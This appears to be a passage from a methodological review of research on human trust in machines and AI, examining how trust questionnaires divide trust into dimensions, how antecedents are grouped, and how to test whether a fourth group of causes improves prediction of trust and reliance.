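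### Splitting a factor into two pairs

Suppose a hospital surveys its nurses with fourteen questions, four of which are about context, two on the task and two on the hospital's rules. The three-factor model groups all four together, and the four-factor model separates the task questions from the rules questions.

If every loading is 0.8 and the task and organisation factors correlate at 0.9, the model predicts a correlation of 0.64 between items in the same pair and 0.58 between items in different pairs. The case for the fourth factor depends on this difference of 0.06. With 197 nurses, the standard error of a single correlation of 0.64 is about 0.04, or two-thirds of the difference.

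Similar wording could also produce the gap. If Szabó and colleagues had kept both questions about errors, whose answers correlated at 0.885, the two might have formed their own factor. That factor would have looked like a finding about trust, but it might have shown only that people answer similar questions similarly.

The four context questions alone can't distinguish these explanations, because a two-factor model makes the same predictions as a one-factor model with some extra overlap between the questions in one pair. Distinguishing them requires the other ten questions. If the task and the organisation are different factors, the two pairs should relate differently to the person and machine factors. For example, a nurse's experience might correlate with her view of the task but not with her view of the rules. If only the wording overlaps, both pairs should relate to the person and machine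 factors in the same pattern.

Some researchers test whether the correlation between two factors differs significantly from 1, an approach that *HTMT2* describes. In a large enough sample, a correlation of 0.95 would pass this test, even though the two factors would be nearly interchangeable.

The evidence is weaker still if the analyst looks at the answers before deciding how to split the questions. Four questions can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and choosing the best one makes a chance gap more likely to look real. Szabó and colleagues' large factor has eight questions, which can be divided into two groups of at least two in 119 ways. A convincing test would have at least three questions for each proposed factor, fix the groups beforehand and fit the model to people whose answers were not used to choose the groups.

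### Rating what matters

In *Analyzing Trust in AI*, Fischer and Schellenbach (2026) also use three groups of antecedents, but they defined the groups in advance from the literature and nine pilot studies. The technical group contains stability, ease of use, privacy and ethics, comprehensibility and accuracy. The social group contains traceability, reliability, accountability, competence and similarity to humans. The third group, which they call evaluation factors, contains AI's reputation in the media, the developer's reputation, experience with other AI systems, other people's experiences and published tests.

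The technical and social groups both mostly describe the machine, and the evaluation group mixes the person's experience with their surroundings, so the groups do not match the person, the machine and the context. A factor analysis might well have produced different groups, because the questionnaire puts precise results in the technical group and reliable results in the social group, and respondents may not see much difference between the two.

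Fischer and Schellenbach asked 258 people to rate 17 statements about a chatbot and the same 17 about an autonomous vehicle, then compared the average ratings. The vehicle's average was significantly higher for 14 of the statements. The other three, on privacy, respectful behaviour and similarity to humans, did not differ significantly. They conclude that no single ranking of the antecedents of trust holds for every AI system, and their results support this. But they did not run a factor analysis, and a comparison of averages can't show which statements belong together. If every respondent rated accuracy one point higher, its average would rise by a point but its correlations with the other statements would stay the same.

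The statements all begin "To use the AI system", and most then state a requirement, such as that the system be responsive or easy to use. Agreement therefore measures how strongly people require something before they will use a system, and use is a form of reliance, not trust. The higher ratings for autonomous vehicles probably mean that people demand more of a car than of a chatbot, which they could do even if they trusted the car less.

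People's ratings of how important a cause of trust is also don't measure how much the cause varies or how much trust changes when it does. Suppose every nurse in a hospital rates a low false-alarm rate as essential, and every ward uses the same alarm with the same false-alarm rate. That rate explains none of the differences in trust between nurses, because it doesn't vary. Trust might still change a lot if the hospital bought an alarm with fewer false alarms.

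People may also misjudge what influences them. Fischer and Schellenbach's respondents rated other people's experiences with AI as less important than their own. Yet social influence had one of the highest correlations with trust in Yu's meta-analysis, even if the way researchers measured it inflated the figure. Respondents might not notice that their friends' opinions affect them, or might not like to admit it.

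To measure effects on trust with a survey, Fischer and Schellenbach would have had to ask each person how much they trusted a particular chatbot or vehicle and how they judged it on each antecedent. Even then, only an experiment could show whether an antecedent causes trust.

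## Three and four dimensions of trust itself

Researchers usually measure how much people trust a particular machine by asking them to rate their agreement with statements such as "I can trust the system". Many of these questionnaires divide trust into three or four dimensions, each with its own score. The dimensions are parts of the attitude of trust, or beliefs close to it, whereas the factors in the person, machine and context groups are causes of trust.

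### From ability, integrity and benevolence to performance, process and purpose

In Mayer and colleagues' model of trust between people, we judge others on three qualities. Ability means having the skills the task requires. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts. Benevolence means wanting to do that person good, apart from any personal gain. A nurse might, for example, think a new colleague kind but unskilled.

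Lee and See adapted these qualities to machines. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people use it for that. For example, a nurse is judging process if she trusts a patient alarm because it waits a few seconds before sounding, so that a patient's movement doesn't set it off.

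Performance corresponds to ability, and purpose to benevolence, although a machine has no goodwill of its own. Some questionnaires therefore ask about the people behind the machine, and one German scale has a dimension for the developers' intentions. In their meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, Razin and Feigh (2023) warn against the label "benevolence" because it may imply that a machine is kind and caring.

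Process is a looser match for integrity. The nurse could understand exactly how an alarm works and still object that it sells patients' data. Razin and Feigh group questions about process with questions about ease of use, under a heading they call the shared mental model, and put questions about integrity under structural trust. They count structural trust as part of trust but the shared mental model as an antecedent, so on their reading process, one of Lee and See's three dimensions, is mostly a cause of trust.

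Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle wrote a four-part scale for trust in robots. Respondents rate how well each of sixteen words or phrases describes the robot, or answer that it does not fit. The four parts are reliable (with items such as "predictable" and "consistent"), capable ("skilled", "competent"), ethical ("principled", "has integrity") and sincere ("genuine", "candid"). Reliable and capable belong to a broader dimension of performance, and ethical and sincere to a broader moral one. Ullman and Malle's later version adds benevolence and has five parts: reliable, competent, ethical, transparent and benevolent.

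The table matches the schemes approximately. A dash means that the scheme has no clear equivalent.

| What the nurse believes | Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See | Ullman and Malle, first version | Ullman and Malle, later version | Razin and Feigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm does its job well | Ability | Performance | Reliable, capable | Reliable, competent | Capability-based trust |
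| The alarm and its maker keep to acceptable principles | Integrity | Process, in part | Ethical, sincere | Ethical, transparent | Structural trust |
| She understands how it works | – | Process | – | – | Shared mental model (an antecedent) |
| The alarm and its maker support her goals | Benevolence | Purpose | – | Benevolent | Affective trust |

### One dimension or two in the Jian scale

The most widely used trust questionnaire is the scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Five of its twelve statements express distrust: the system is deceptive, it behaves in an underhanded manner, its actions will cause harm, the respondent is suspicious of it, and the respondent is wary of it. The other seven express trust, for example that the system is reliable or has integrity.

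Jian and her co-authors started from a list of words rather than a theory of trust. According to Razin and Feigh, they cut 176 words to 30 and grouped these by how closely related 30 students judged them to be. They then wrote the statements from the groups that described trust between people, although they had a separate set of groups for trust in machines. "Integrity" was grouped with "honour" in the set for people but not in the set for machines. Razin and Feigh suggest that integrity in a machine may mean soundness rather than virtue.

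Jian and her co-authors concluded that trust and distrust were opposite ends of one dimension, because ratings of the two were strongly negatively correlated. Many researchers therefore reverse the answers to the five distrust statements, so that 2 on the seven-point scale becomes 6, and then average all twelve answers.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, tested whether one dimension was enough. They showed 1,485 people in the United States two short videos each, one of a machine working well and one of a different machine failing. The machines were an automated car and a chatbot. In the failure videos, the car appeared not to slow for a pedestrian and the chatbot claimed that the sky was brown.

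The one-factor model fitted poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.157 (lower is better) and a CFI of 0.887 (closer to 1 is better). An exploratory analysis then supported two factors, trust and distrust. The statement about being wary loaded about equally on both, and the one about being familiar with the AI was only weakly related to either. Scharowski and colleagues dropped these two statements, and a two-factor model of the remaining ten fitted better, with a CFI of 0.961 and an RMSEA of 0.110, although the RMSEA still missed their target of 0.06.

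These figures can't show how much the second factor helped, because the two models contain different statements. Some of the improvement may come from dropping two troublesome statements. The exploratory analysis is better evidence because it used all twelve.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found the same two factors using written stories about AI systems. They explored the factor structure in one sample of 270 people and tested it in another 270. The statement about being wary again loaded on both factors in the first sample. In the second, the model fitted better with that statement under distrust (RMSEA 0.09) than under trust (0.11).

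The two factors therefore seem to be a stable finding for this scale, but it is much less clear that they represent two attitudes. The distrust statements are all negative, and people answer negative statements differently. Some respondents agree with whatever they read, and others miss the negative meaning. Once the five distrust statements are reverse-scored, both habits lower their scores but not those of the other statements, so the five vary together for reasons unrelated to trust. Both research teams acknowledge that wording could explain their result.

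"The AI has integrity" and "The AI is deceptive" are both about honesty, but "The AI has integrity" loaded on the trust factor (0.84) with the statements about reliability. The split therefore doesn't seem to be between competence and morals, as it is in Ullman and Malle's scale, unless people took "integrity" to mean soundness. A better test would add positive statements about honesty and negative ones about competence, such as "The AI often fails", and check which factor each loads on.

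Scharowski and colleagues also have some evidence beyond the factor analysis. Trust correlated at 0.40 with positive emotions while watching the video and at −0.32 with negative ones, whereas distrust correlated at −0.14 and 0.46. If distrust were just low trust, the two patterns should mirror each other, but they don't. However, people who readily agree with negative items might report both more negative emotions and more distrust, so this evidence has the same weakness.

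They also tested a newer questionnaire for AI by Hoffman and colleagues. It has eight statements, and a single factor fitted the responses well (RMSEA 0.073, CFI 0.986). But only one statement is negative, so the questionnaire could hardly have shown a separate distrust factor even if distrust were separate from trust.

The factors also depend on which machine people rate. The ten-statement model came close to the target for the failing chatbot (RMSEA 0.064) but not for the other three videos (0.109 to 0.120). Across all the videos, trust and distrust correlated at −0.67, partly because almost everyone gave the failing machines low trust and high distrust. The averages and standard deviations for each video imply that differences between videos alone would produce a correlation of about −0.44. Removing those differences leaves a correlation of about −0.41 among people who watched the same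 video. Trust and distrust therefore look more like one dimension when a study mixes good and bad machines than when everyone rates the same one.

Whether a study finds a dimension of trust can also depend on the machine. Razin and Feigh point out that people in a laboratory often don't consider that a robot moving objects might have hostile goals or break rules. If everyone gives the robot the same rating for honesty, factor analysis can't find an honesty factor, because it relies on differences between people's answers. Asking about deception can also make people suspicious.

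Researchers disagree about whether to reduce the Jian scale to a single score. Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against it, because an average can't separate people who distrust a machine from people who know too little about it to trust it. McGrath and colleagues think a single score is acceptable, since answers to the twelve statements are highly consistent. They also made a three-statement version (confident, reliable, can trust) with no distrust statements. In two experiments on an assistant that recommends phone plans, a model with the short version explained 85% and 88% of the variance in people's intention to follow its advice, compared with 80% and 76% for the same model with the full scale. Different people answered each version, about 90 per group, so the gap may be due to chance. But the distrust statements did not visibly help to predict intentions about phone plans,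 where little is at stake.

The main theoretical argument for two dimensions is that someone can be high in both trust and distrust. Scharowski and colleagues describe a person who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references. The nurse might likewise trust the alarm on oxygen and distrust it on heart rhythms. But one dimension of trust, with a different value for each task, could explain these cases equally well. Asking her about each task separately would help distinguish these explanations, but a questionnaire about "the system" can't.

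### How the items decide the number

Razin and Feigh also review a widely cited questionnaire on trust in computers. Madsen and Gregor, who published it in 2000, proposed five dimensions, including understandability and personal attachment. Their factor analysis of 75 people's answers also gave five factors, but not the same five. Other researchers later tested the questionnaire and found four factors.

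Chancey and colleagues then adapted Madsen and Gregor's scale to match Lee and See's performance, process and purpose. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from earlier experiments in which people had answered this version and the Jian scale, in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*. A multilevel analysis separates differences between people from differences among one person's repeated answers, which an ordinary factor analysis mixes together. They found that performance, process and purpose were distinct factors in Chancey's scale, and that trust and distrust were distinct factors in Jian's.

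The same research programme supports three dimensions with one questionnaire and two with another. Each analysis recovered the divisions that the designers had written into the questionnaire's statements. This shows that people can tell performance, process and purpose apart when asked about each, but not that trust has only those parts.

Yamani and colleagues also found that the two scales were only weakly related. If both measured the same attitude, people who scored high on one should usually score high on the other. Scharowski and colleagues, by contrast, found a correlation of 0.93 between the trust statements in Jian's scale and Hoffman's scale, but Hoffman's scale took some of its statements from Jian's. The weak relation is a problem for anyone who pools studies of trust, because a false alarm might lower the score for performance a good deal and the score for distrust only slightly.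 The average would then depend on which questionnaire the studies used.

A questionnaire can gain and lose dimensions before anyone analyses the answers, as happened with a scale for distance learners. *Trust in AI* (Üstün and five co-authors, 2026), which is separate from the earlier review and talk of that name, reports the scale's development with 837 students at Anadolu University in Turkey. Of these, 412 took part in the exploratory analysis, 307 in the confirmatory analysis, and 118 in a trial of the finished scale.

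Üstün and colleagues planned eight dimensions: fairness, comprehensibility, benefit, trust, risk, ethics and data privacy, human-likeness, and personal commitment. They wrote 47 statements, asked 13 experts to rate them, and dropped 17 based on the ratings. The 17 included three of the four statements on comprehensibility, such as "I know how AI works", and all four on whether AI's data sources, decisions and lines of responsibility are clear. They dropped the last comprehensibility statement after the exploratory analysis. This left no statements about what Lee and See would call process, mainly because the experts had rejected them, not because students' answers had shown process to be irrelevant.

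The final 21 statements formed five factors: justice, benefit and usability, trust, ethics and data privacy, and human-likeness. The five-factor model fitted the second sample acceptably (RMSEA 0.06, CFI 0.95) after the researchers let three pairs of similar statements share some extra variance. Two results weaken the case for five factors. In the exploratory analysis, the largest factor explained 42% of the variance and the others 4% to 6% each, which suggests that a general liking for AI dominates the answers. The three surviving negative statements, about unexpected outcomes, ethical concerns and privacy concerns, all loaded on the ethics factor. Two of them dropped out in the confirmatory analysis, and the third had the lowest loading of all 21 statements (0.50). Negative wording may have helped shape that factor, as it may have in the Jian scale.

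The labels also mix causes of trust with parts of trust. The factor called trust contains statements about errors and consistency, which Lee and See would call performance. The human-likeness factor contains statements on topics such as AI's use of human-like humour. Hancock's scheme puts human-like features among the machine-related causes of trust, and a student could find a chatbot funny without trusting it.

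### How the dimensions relate to overall trust

Razin and Feigh investigated whether the many trust questionnaires describe one structure under different names. They collected 173 experiments published up to June 2021, which used 62 different questionnaires. About a third of the experiments used a questionnaire developed for that experiment. Razin and Feigh then took 25 adequately tested questionnaires with several dimensions each and sorted those dimensions into ten categories.

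Their model arranges the ten in a rough sequence, starting with a general faith in technology. Three situational factors come next: familiarity with the system, how normal the situation seems, and the person's emotional response. These feed the shared mental model, which supports three kinds of trust. Capability-based trust is the belief that the machine can do the job, affective trust is the belief that it supports the person's goals, and structural trust is the belief that it will follow norms and laws. The three kinds shape general trust, which questionnaires measure by asking directly whether people trust the machine. General trust influences the intention to use it.

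The three kinds of trust are close to Mayer's ability, benevolence and integrity, but researchers have not studied them equally. Of the 25 questionnaires, 19 included capability, 15 affective trust and only 9 structural trust.

To estimate how the categories are linked, Razin and Feigh pooled regressions and similar models from 15 studies. They expressed each link as a partial correlation, which is the correlation between two variables after controlling for the others in the model. The table gives the main links, with values adjusted for publication bias where available.

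| Link | Studies | Partial correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mental model and general trust | 7 | 0.52 | 0.47 to 0.57 |
| Capability-based trust and general trust | 7 | 0.47 | 0.26 to 0.67 |
| Structural trust and general trust | 5 | 0.40 | 0.34 to 0.46 |
| Affective trust and general trust | 8 | 0.37 | 0.17 to 0.57 |
| General trust and intention to use | 7 | 0.63 | 0.60 to 0.66 |
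| Capability-based trust and intention to use | 3 | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.53 |
| Structural trust and intention to use | 1 | 0.12 | −0.02 to 0.38 |

All three kinds of trust are about equally related to general trust, and their intervals overlap, so the results don't support ranking them. They suggest that measuring only competence misses part of general trust. The nurse's overall trust in the alarm probably depends partly on whether she thinks it will follow the rules and serve her goals. Competence may matter more when she decides whether to use the alarm, but the comparison with structural trust comes from a single study.

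A partial correlation depends on what else the researchers measured. Capability-based and affective trust correlate strongly (0.66), so researchers who measure only capability-based trust will attribute some of the effect of affective trust to it. The 0.66 comes from two studies with widely different results. The interval in Razin and Feigh's table, 0.27 to 0.59, looks like a copying error, because it doesn't contain 0.66 and is identical to the interval in the row above.

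Most of the model is less well supported than it appears in the table. Razin and Feigh examined 29 links, of which 15 come from one study each and only nine from three or more. Seven of those nine vary widely between studies. Most participants also filled in every scale in one sitting, which may inflate the correlations, as it may have for social influence in Yu's results.

The model's distinction between causes and parts of trust is partly a matter of labelling. Razin and Feigh called a factor an antecedent if it came early in the sequence and a kind of trust if it came late, and they acknowledge that the distinction isn't sharp. For three of the links, one study had the influence running in the opposite direction from the others. Regressions on answers collected at the same time can't show which direction is right.

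### What the dimensions imply for groups of causes

The number of dimensions does not determine the number of groups of causes. Causes from different groups can change the same dimension. The nurse's belief that the alarm performs well could change because the manufacturer reduces false alerts (machine), a colleague praises it (context), or she learns to attach the sensor properly (person). One cause can also change several dimensions. News that the manufacturer had hidden a fault might change her view of its competence, honesty and intentions together.

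Razin and Feigh's ten categories can't be used to test a three-group or four-group model either, because the two researchers deliberately left out features of the robot and its surroundings and included only what people perceive or believe. A ward's staffing level, for example, could affect trust strongly but wouldn't fit any of the ten.

Separate dimensions are more useful for finding out which part of trust a cause affects. Razin and Feigh report that in their own earlier experiments, familiarity affected capability-based trust but not structural trust. In McGrath and colleagues' experiments, one story described a phone-plan assistant that had recommended a plan with poor reception, and another described an assistant that had put paying companies at the top of the list without saying so. Compared with a good assistant, both failures lowered the average score on the Jian scale by about two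 standard deviations or more (d = 1.9 and 2.5), but the single score doesn't show that one assistant was incompetent and the other biased.

The same problem could hide the effect of a fourth group. If a hospital starts using alarm records to discipline staff, nurses might doubt the alarm's purpose while still believing that it detects real drops in oxygen. A study that measured only trust in the alarm's performance could find that the organisation has no effect, and a study that averaged every dimension could find a weak one. To find out whether the organisation or the task needs its own group, researchers would have to measure the dimensions separately as well as the causes.

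## Whether a fourth group improves prediction

Suppose a hospital asks 300 nurses how much they trust its patient alarms and records four antecedents for each nurse. A regression looks for the weighted sum of these antecedents that best matches the nurses' trust, and gives each one its own coefficient:

trust = a + (b₁ × willingness to trust technology) + (b₂ × false-alarm rate) + (b₃ × number of patients) + (b₄ × difficulty of the readings) + error

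Moving the number of patients and the difficulty of the readings from context to a new task group changes no coefficient or prediction, because the equation does not include the group headings. The same is true of any other method that takes the antecedents one at a time. However, a researcher who adds up the variance explained under each heading will now attribute to the task some of the variance previously attributed to context.

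A new heading may prompt researchers to measure something they would otherwise have left out, such as the hospital's rules for answering alarms, but a three-group model that listed the rules under context would gain just as much. The number of headings matters when researchers reduce each group to a single score, because four scores can carry information that three lose. (Some statistical methods also use the headings during fitting, for example by pulling the coefficients within a group towards their average, and the number of headings matters there too.)

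### What averaging loses

An invented example shows the size of the loss. Two context antecedents, the number of patients and the noise on the ward, are uncorrelated with each other, and both are measured in standard deviations, as is trust. Trust falls by 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in the number of patients, and noise has no effect. Entered as separate predictors, the two antecedents explain 0.4² + 0² = 0.16, or 16% of the variance in trust.

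If the researcher averages the two variables into one context score, the score's correlation with trust is (−0.4 + 0) ÷ √2 = −0.28, because the sum of two uncorrelated standardised variables has a standard deviation of √2. The score therefore explains 8% of the variance in trust (−0.28 squared), half of the 16% that the same measurements explain when the variables are kept separate.

With two antecedents that correlate with each other at r, the general rule is:

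loss in variance explained = (1 − r) × (b₁ − b₂)² ÷ 2

The table applies it to uncorrelated antecedents.

| Effect of first antecedent | Effect of second antecedent | Explained separately | Explained by the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0 | 16% | 8% |
| −0.4 | −0.3 | 25% | 24.5% |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | 32% | 32% |
| −0.4 | 0.4 | 32% | 0% |

Averaging antecedents loses almost no predictive power when their effects are similar, and all of it when their effects are equal and opposite. A fourth group therefore improves prediction only if it separates context items that have different effects. Yu's meta-analysis found a large correlation for social influence and near-zero correlations for task complexity and risk, which suggests that some ways of splitting the context group would help. But if an author puts both the patients and the noise in the task group, the four-group model loses the same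 8 points as the three-group model.

A score also has the advantage of needing one coefficient instead of several. In a small sample, a regression can fit separate coefficients to chance patterns in the data, so an average may predict new nurses' trust better than the full list does, even if it loses some real information.

### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would use the same people, the same antecedents and the same measure of trust for both models. The researchers would decide which item belongs under which heading before looking at the answers, calculate three scores and then four, and fit one regression to each set. They would then compare the variance explained:

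R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared differences from average trust)

On the data used for fitting, the four-score model's R² is always at least as high as the three-score model's, because the three-score model is a special case of it in which the coefficients of the task score and the rest of the context have a fixed ratio. Chance alone raises R² by roughly 1 ÷ (n − 1) for each useless predictor, where n is the number of people. With 118 people, twelve useless predictors would explain about 10% of the variance.

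The researchers would therefore also have to predict the trust of people whose answers they had not used to fit the model. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the sample into five parts, fit the model to four, predict the fifth, and repeat until they have predicted every part. If each nurse rates the alarm on many occasions, they should keep all of a nurse's ratings in the same part. Otherwise the predictions can rely on a particular nurse always giving high ratings, which doesn't help to predict the ratings of a new nurse.

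Two further comparisons would make the result easier to interpret. A model with every antecedent entered separately would show how much information the scores lose in total. The second comparison would split the context items into two groups at random, many times. If a random split improves prediction as much as a split between task and surroundings, the task heading has no special merit.

The test needs a reasonably large sample. To detect a gain in R² four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need approximately this many people:

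n = 7.85 × (1 − R² of the larger model) ÷ gain in R²

If the four-score model explains 30% of the variance, detecting a gain of 8 percentage points requires about 70 people, and detecting a gain of 2 points requires about 275.

A limited search of PubMed and arXiv found no study that compares three-group and four-group models of human-machine trust in this way, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest studies analyze several groups of factors together in the same people, but don't compare different ways of grouping the factors.

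### Predicting reported trust

In Lin, Panganiban and colleagues (2022), *Trust in the Danger Zone*, 118 students played a soldier scouting a convoy route with a robot partner. At each of 24 city scenes, the robot reported a threat or declared the area safe. It gave half of the students physical reasons, such as traces of chemicals, and the other half psychological reasons, such as signs of stress in people's faces. The students rated their confidence in each report and how likely they were to act on it, and the average of the two ratings was the measure of trust.

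Lin and colleagues entered the predictors in steps, so their analysis comes closest to the gain-in-R² part of a fair test. The robot's type of reasoning, a machine variable, explained 0.3% of the variance in trust. Five measures of the students' attitudes to robots and automation added 18.2 percentage points, and the products of those five with the type of reasoning added 11.7 more. For example, students' confidence in robots' psychological judgements, measured beforehand, correlated with trust at 0.42 when the robot reasoned psychologically and at −0.10 when it reasoned physically. A model with separate terms for the person and the machine but no products would have missed this difference.

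The 11.7-point figure is probably too high. Adjusting for the number of predictors reduces it to about 9 points and lowers the total from 30% to 23%. The researchers also chose some of the five measures because they correlated with trust in one condition or the other in the same data, which inflates the result, and the adjustment doesn't correct for this. They did not test the equation on new people.

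This regression could not include context, because every student saw the same scenes and the researchers averaged across them, so they analysed context separately. Some scenes looked more dangerous than others, with broken windows, abandoned bags or angry crowds. The level of danger had only a small effect on trust by itself (a partial η² of 0.05, meaning 5% of the variance left over after removing the other effects). Whether the scene matched the robot's report had a much larger effect, with a partial η² of 0.67. Trust averaged about 4 out of 5 when the robot reported a threat in a dangerous scene or safety in a calm one, and about 2.5 when the two conflicted. A danger score would therefore have predicted little, whichever group of factors it was placed in, unless it was multiplied by the robot's decision.

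Kaufman, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles*, tested their predictions on people whose data they had not used to fit the models. They surveyed 1,457 young adults, mostly students, and predicted whether each person's trust in self-driving cars was high or low. The trust measure combined ten questions, including whether the person would feel safe in such a car. The best model used 130 variables. Its accuracy, averaged over the high-trust and low-trust groups, was 85.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

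Accuracy was 84.6% with only the questions about the cars' risks and benefits. Adding all the other variables, from personality and culture to driving style, raised it by 1.2 points, less than the 2-point standard deviation between the five folds. Without the risk and benefit questions, accuracy fell to 73.8%. But the overlap between these questions and the measure of trust probably exaggerates their predictive value. For example, agreeing that self-driving cars can reduce crashes is close to answering the question about feeling safe.

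The survey also gives some support to an organisation group. Trust in technology companies, carmakers and government ranked 8th, 10th and 14th in importance among the 130 variables, and trust in companies and carmakers came first and second when Kaufman and colleagues removed the risks and benefits. They suggest that people may realise the cars will only work well if the organisations behind them do, or that some people may be more trusting of everything. The second explanation would put these answers in the person group. The researchers did not remove only these three questions, so nobody knows how much accuracy they add.

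Everyone in the survey read the same description of an ordinary commute, so there was no task variable. Comparing two models of the survey data still gives a rough test of interactions. The best model, a random forest, can detect interactions and nonlinear effects without anyone specifying them, whereas a logistic regression uses a weighted sum of the variables. The regression reached 84.0%, so allowing for interactions of every kind added at most about 2 points. Both models' figures may be slightly high, because the researchers seem to have chosen the 130 variables using the whole sample before dividing it.

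In the older experiments with the simulated orange-juice plant, John Lee and Neville Moray had operators rate their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials over three days, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023). Lee and Moray first predicted each rating from the plant's efficiency and faults on that trial. They then added its efficiency and faults on the previous trial, as in Rahman's later equation, and the operator's previous rating.

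Earlier trust does not fit naturally under any heading in either scheme. A test of a fourth group that follows nurses over several shifts would need to include it, or the effect of earlier trust could be mistaken for the effect of a task variable.

### Predicting reliance

Task variables have a clearer effect on reliance. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (Gall and Stanton, 2024), 31 people played a simple air-traffic game, steering aircraft around a danger zone while an AI teammate suggested routes. Every teammate had the same error rates. The teammate looked like a person or a machine and had a rank of one, two or three stars, while the player had two. The aircraft carried passengers or supplies. Easy missions had four aircraft, and hard ones had up to eight.

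Players accepted 1,688 of the 8,195 recommendations. They rejected or ignored the others, or took over the aircraft themselves. Accepting a recommendation is reliance, though Gall and Stanton call it trust.

Hard missions had the largest effect, cutting the odds of acceptance by more than half (odds ratio 0.43, 95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.49). The odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of anything else. For a high-ranked, human-like teammate on a flight carrying passengers, the chance of acceptance fell from about 31% to 16%. The odds were also lower for machine-like teammates than for human-like ones (0.68) and higher for low-ranked teammates than for high-ranked ones (1.56). Whether the aircraft carried passengers or supplies made no difference by itself (1.00).

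The cargo mattered only in combination with other variables. When the aircraft carried supplies, players were more inclined to accept advice from low-ranked and equal-ranked machine-like teammates, with odds ratios of 2.1 and 1.7 for the interactions. A regression with only main effects would have given reason to drop the cargo variable.

Difficulty and cargo closely resemble the invented example, since difficulty has a strong effect and cargo has almost none. Both describe the mission, so an author with a separate task group would probably put both in it. Averaging them would then hide much of the effect of difficulty, as it would for an author with three groups.

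These results have several weaknesses. Hard missions had more aircraft to handle within the same 40 seconds, so some players may have had no time to click, but Gall and Stanton counted an ignored recommendation as a lack of trust. The effect of rank, which could stand for the organisation, is doubtful because players' ratings of how far each teammate led or followed did not vary with its stars. Gall and Stanton report no term for the individual player, so their regression apparently treats 8,195 decisions by 31 people as independent, which can make the confidence intervals too narrow.

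Even taken at face value, the model predicts single decisions poorly. McFadden's R², a standard measure of improvement over using the overall acceptance rate alone, is about 0.04 when calculated from the published figures, and difficulty accounts for roughly half of that. By the published coefficients, no combination of conditions gives a recommendation more than about a 42% chance of acceptance. A yes-or-no prediction from the model would therefore always be no, which is right 79% of the time but can be made without the model.

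Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, measured something closer to trust alongside a form of reliance. They showed 232 people videos of a self-driving car that always drove correctly but sometimes explained itself wrongly. For example, the car might brake for a pedestrian but announce a cyclist. After each video, people rated how comfortable they would be relying on the car and chose between relying on it and taking control, both on a scale of 0 to 10.

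Participants also rated how risky and how difficult each driving situation was. Higher risk of harm lowered both comfort (−0.43) and the choice to rely on the car (−0.74). Greater difficulty raised the choice to rely on the car (+0.60) and had no significant effect on comfort. If the coefficients are per point, a situation rated one point higher on both risk and difficulty lowers the choice to rely on the car by only 0.14, so a single score combining the two ratings would hide most of their separate effects.

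A fourth group would fix this only if harm went under context and difficulty under the task. Yu put both risk and complexity under the task, where they would still be averaged together. The opposite signs are also uncertain, because ratings of harm and difficulty correlated at 0.69 across only 24 situations, which makes their effects hard to separate. Participants stated a preference about a video and could not actually take the wheel.

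Kaufman and colleagues also tested interactions between the machine's errors and the context. When the car gave a wrong reason for a correct action, the loss of comfort was smaller in riskier situations and larger in more difficult ones. When the car also misdescribed its action, neither interaction was significant. They attribute this to large errors outweighing the circumstances.

In the two experiments, difficulty had opposite effects on reliance. A model of reliance that Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues review, by Gao and Lee, suggests how that can happen:

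preference for automation = trust in the automation − confidence in doing the task oneself

Hard driving may have lowered people's confidence in their own driving without changing their trust in the car, which would raise reliance. In the aircraft game, players may have had too little time to use advice they would otherwise have taken. A harder oxygen reading might make the nurse less sure of the alarm but even less sure of her own judgement, so that she relies on the alarm more while trusting it less. A task coefficient estimated from trust can therefore have the wrong sign for reliance, and vice versa.

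*From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* (Tang, Lu and You, 2026) examined the link between the two outcomes in a driving simulator. Thirty young men filled in questionnaires on personality, trust in other people and initial trust in automation. They then drove with full automation, manually, and with partial automation they had to supervise. Tang and colleagues use "situational trust" for what they recorded during the drives, including braking times, hazard detection and where the drivers looked. These behavioural measures are closer to reliance than to trust.

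Initial trust did not reliably predict any of the outcomes (every correlation was 0.34 or smaller). Trust in other people did predict one. Men who trusted other people more braked more slowly under partial automation, relative to their manual driving (R² = 0.15), although they had reported less initial trust in automation. Because this outcome is a difference between two levels of automation, the result is in effect an interaction between a person variable and a machine variable.

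The experiment is weak evidence for that product. Tang and colleagues list 36 correlations between the questionnaires and the behavioural measures. Four were significant, and about two would be expected to be significant by chance. The R² of 0.15 comes from a correlation of 0.39, but the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme scores, was 0.34 and not significant. Everyone also drove in the same order, with partial automation last. Because they all did the same highway task, the experiment can't show whether a task variable would have improved prediction.

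### Products with the task

Every study that tested products between groups found some that were significant, and a fourth group increases the number of possible products. Bonnie Muir proposed an equation for trust, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues reproduce, with seven terms: three expectations about a machine, the three products of two expectations, and the product of all three. Muir's expectations are dimensions of trust, not groups of causes, but the arithmetic is the same, so an equation with four group scores and all their products would have 15 terms.

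Other research supports some products with the task. For the product of task and machine, Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite a finding that people lose more trust in automation that fails on easy tasks than in automation that fails on difficult ones. A nurse should therefore lose more trust in an alarm that misses an obvious drop in oxygen than in one that misses a borderline case. For the product of person and task, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* cites research in which people without expertise relied on AI advice more heavily, and often wrongly, as tasks became more complex. It adds that studies often leave out difficulty when they measure whether people rely on AI appropriately.

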